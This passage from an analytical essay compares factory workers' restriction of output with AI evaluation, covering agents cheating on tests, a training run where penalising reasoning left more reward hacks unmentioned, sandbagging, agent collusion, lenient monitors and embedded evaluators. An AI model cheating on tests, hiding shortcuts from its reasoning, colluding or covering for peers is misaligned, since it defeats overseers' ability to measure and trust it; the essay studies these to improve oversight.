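The designer could keep these tasks and let agents report a broken one for partial credit. Count a pass as 1, and let v be the credit for a report that turns out to be correct. Let b be the chance, as far as the agent can tell, that the task is broken. Let q be its chance of passing honestly and s its chance of getting a pass by cheating. An agent that only wants credit should report the task when

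bv > q and bv > s

Suppose v is 0.5. After days of failure, an agent thinks a task is 80 percent likely to be broken (b) and gives itself a 5 percent chance of solving it (q). A report is then worth 0.4, far more than carrying on. If the agent thinks the task is probably sound, with b at 10 percent and q at 30 percent, a report is worth only 0.05, so the agent keeps working. But if cheating has a 60 percent chance of success, the agent does better to cheat in both cases. The option to report therefore works only if the scorer catches most cheating.

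The designer would also have to check each report before giving credit. Crediting every report would recreate the guaranteed 85 cents in Roy's shop. The July test gave no credit for reports, so the incident cannot show whether agents would have used the option.

Agents also cheat on tests that have no known shortage of solvable tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on its standard software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's "time horizon", roughly how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

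| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and judged the model's capability from other benchmark scores and the general trend. In Roy's shop, too, the official records were poor evidence of what a man could do.

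### Reading the reasoning without punishing it

At the Chinese phone factory, operators dropped their own faster methods whenever a manager came into view. AI developers can observe a model's methods by reading its written reasoning, and they may be tempted to penalise what they dislike in it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run that did this by accident and did not contribute to any production model. A penalty on reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that usually accompany hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model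 did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, from 100 to 126. The hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen about a tenth fewer hacks, even though the total had risen.

In a second, similar run, the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence is only two runs at one company. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

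METR credits OpenAI with a similar policy for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, which gave METR some comfort because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The foreman at Hawthorne would have had a similar reason to worry, because he always found the men hard at work.

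A model's reasoning can become uninformative even if developers don't police it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this at its release, because the test that measures it did not yet exist. Even if developers reward only results, a model may learn to hide its shortcuts from the scorer. A developer that stops policing reasoning therefore needs a reliable check on the finished work, as the phone factory had when the curtain was hung.

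The same caution should apply to messages between agents. If developers penalise agents for writing about collusion, the agents may learn to write about it less without colluding less. But the Google result concerns one model's private reasoning, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a group of agents.

### Monitors from another model family

Inspectors and time-checkers in Roy's shop were lenient partly because they worked beside the operators every day. A company that uses an AI model to monitor others can choose one from a different developer. This should help most with shared mistakes, since Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

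The benefit depends on how different the models are. Suppose two monitors each misjudge 10 percent of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1 percent. If their similarity on the measure that Goel and colleagues used is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 percent, so the second monitor removes less than half of the first one's mistakes. This safeguard may also weaken as models improve, because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

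A monitor from a different developer may also have its own reasons to be lenient. The leniency in the peer-preservation experiments extended even to human employees, so changing the developer would not obviously prevent it. In Lee's pricing game, Claude and Gemini sellers colluded more successfully together than copies of either model did alone. The evidence supports choosing monitors by measuring how their mistakes overlap with those of the agents, rather than by who made them.

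### Evaluators who move in

Human evaluators from outside organizations have begun to work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce were to begin similar work at OpenAI a month later.

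*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues for placing outside evaluators within AI developers. Outside evaluators used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise a formal test, but an embedded evaluator can study records of its ordinary work. For much the same reason, Roy learned more by working at his drill than the time-study man did.

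Roy also saw people who worked close to the operators come to accommodate them, partly in return for favours. A resident evaluator gets no favours from the AI agents, but can get them from the company's staff, who have an interest in the models passing.

Access is probably the favour that evaluators need most. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment for its six-week stay. But OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides on each request for further access, so an evaluator who upsets the company may find it harder to get the next request approved. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with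 such ties would probably have to step aside. He also objects to the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive makes with supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

These are reasons to expect some leniency, though they don't show that METR has softened any conclusion. METR is also open about its ties, which helps readers judge its work.

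Some of the terms make leniency easier to notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Apollo's six evaluators explain publicly what limited their four months of work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR used a similar right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. Readers therefore knew that important evidence was missing, but they could not check whether METR had interpreted it correctly.

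Other terms keep the residents from seeing or reporting what they came to find. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found July's research model colluding again, the board's committee would learn of it, but the public report could not include it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it lets the company present a finding as already solved.

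Sydney Von Arx, who had studied the agents' edits to the German wiki, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessor groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

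The observer at Hawthorne heard the men talk all day and had no power over their pay. Some people will be less frank with a resident evaluator whose findings could delay a release. Excluding evaluators from informal conversation makes this worse, because they then see mainly what the company has prepared for them, like the managers who made the surprise inspections Dalton described.

Evaluators who work inside a company probably do become accommodating, but toward the developer rather than the agents. Shorter stays give them less time to become so, but also less time to learn how the company works. Funding and access that did not depend on the company's approval would be a better protection. Even without them, an accommodating insider may still discover more than a strict outsider who sees only the finished model. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns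 that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give its findings little weight in their decisions.

### Rules without penalties

Management's rules in Roy's shop lost their effect when the staff stopped enforcing them. The easiest rule to give an AI agent is an instruction not to collude.

*Institutional AI* (2026) tested such a rule in a simulated Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Sellers collude there by holding output down. Suppose two firms can each make a product for $10 a unit, and the price is $100 minus $1 for each unit the two produce. If each firm maximizes its own profit, each makes 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900. If they agree to make 22.5 units each, the price rises to $55 and each earns about $1,012.

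The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the language models running the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, they received a written constitution that prohibited it. In the third, a public set of rules listed penalties, and a program applied them when it found evidence of coordination. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without a rule and in 5.6 percent of those with penalties. The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement, and the researchers concluded that prohibitions "do not bind under optimisation pressure".

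In the quiz that Tan and colleagues devised, a rule against sharing answers completely stopped copies of Claude Opus 4.6 from doing so, while large groups of Qwen3-8B copies mostly ignored it. A prohibition evidently works on some models in some settings, so an evaluator has to test it on the models concerned.

Penalties also work only if someone can recognise a violation. In the example, an overseer who knows the costs and demand can calculate that honest firms would make 30 units, so an output of 22.5 looks suspicious. An evaluator looking for sandbagging does not know what an honest score would be, so penalising low scores would punish weak models as well as dishonest ones. Penalties are safer for conduct that leaves a clear trace, such as passing messages during a test that forbids them.

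### How well the designs transfer

The designs differ in how much evidence supports using them with AI agents. The table starts with the best supported.

| Design | Evidence from AI systems | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read reasoning but do not penalise it | Google's training run and its comparison run | Small runs of a single model |
| Train a copy on the tested task | Brought out the ability of every sandbagger in the auditing game | People had trained the models to sandbag |
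| Use sound tasks and accept reports of broken ones | Unsolved tasks dominated discussion in July | Nobody has tested the reporting option, and agents cheat on other tasks too |
| Back rules with penalties | Large fall in collusion in the market experiment | The overseer could tell what honest output looked like |
| Bring in overseers from outside | AI judges favour models like themselves | Resident evaluation has only just begun |
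| Promise not to respond to ability | No direct test | Developers cannot promise it in full |

Reading what agents write without penalising them for it ranks first because workers and a model reacted the same way, and both studies had a comparison group. Training agents on the task has equally direct evidence, but it draws little on the factory evidence because nobody in the factories could do anything like it. Probes for collusion would rank below training because they lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar scenarios.

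The promise comes last, even though some of the best factory evidence supports stable rates. The Lancashire spinners could retaliate together against an employer who broke the lists. AI agents have no comparable way to hold a developer to its word, and giving them one would make it easier for them to collude.
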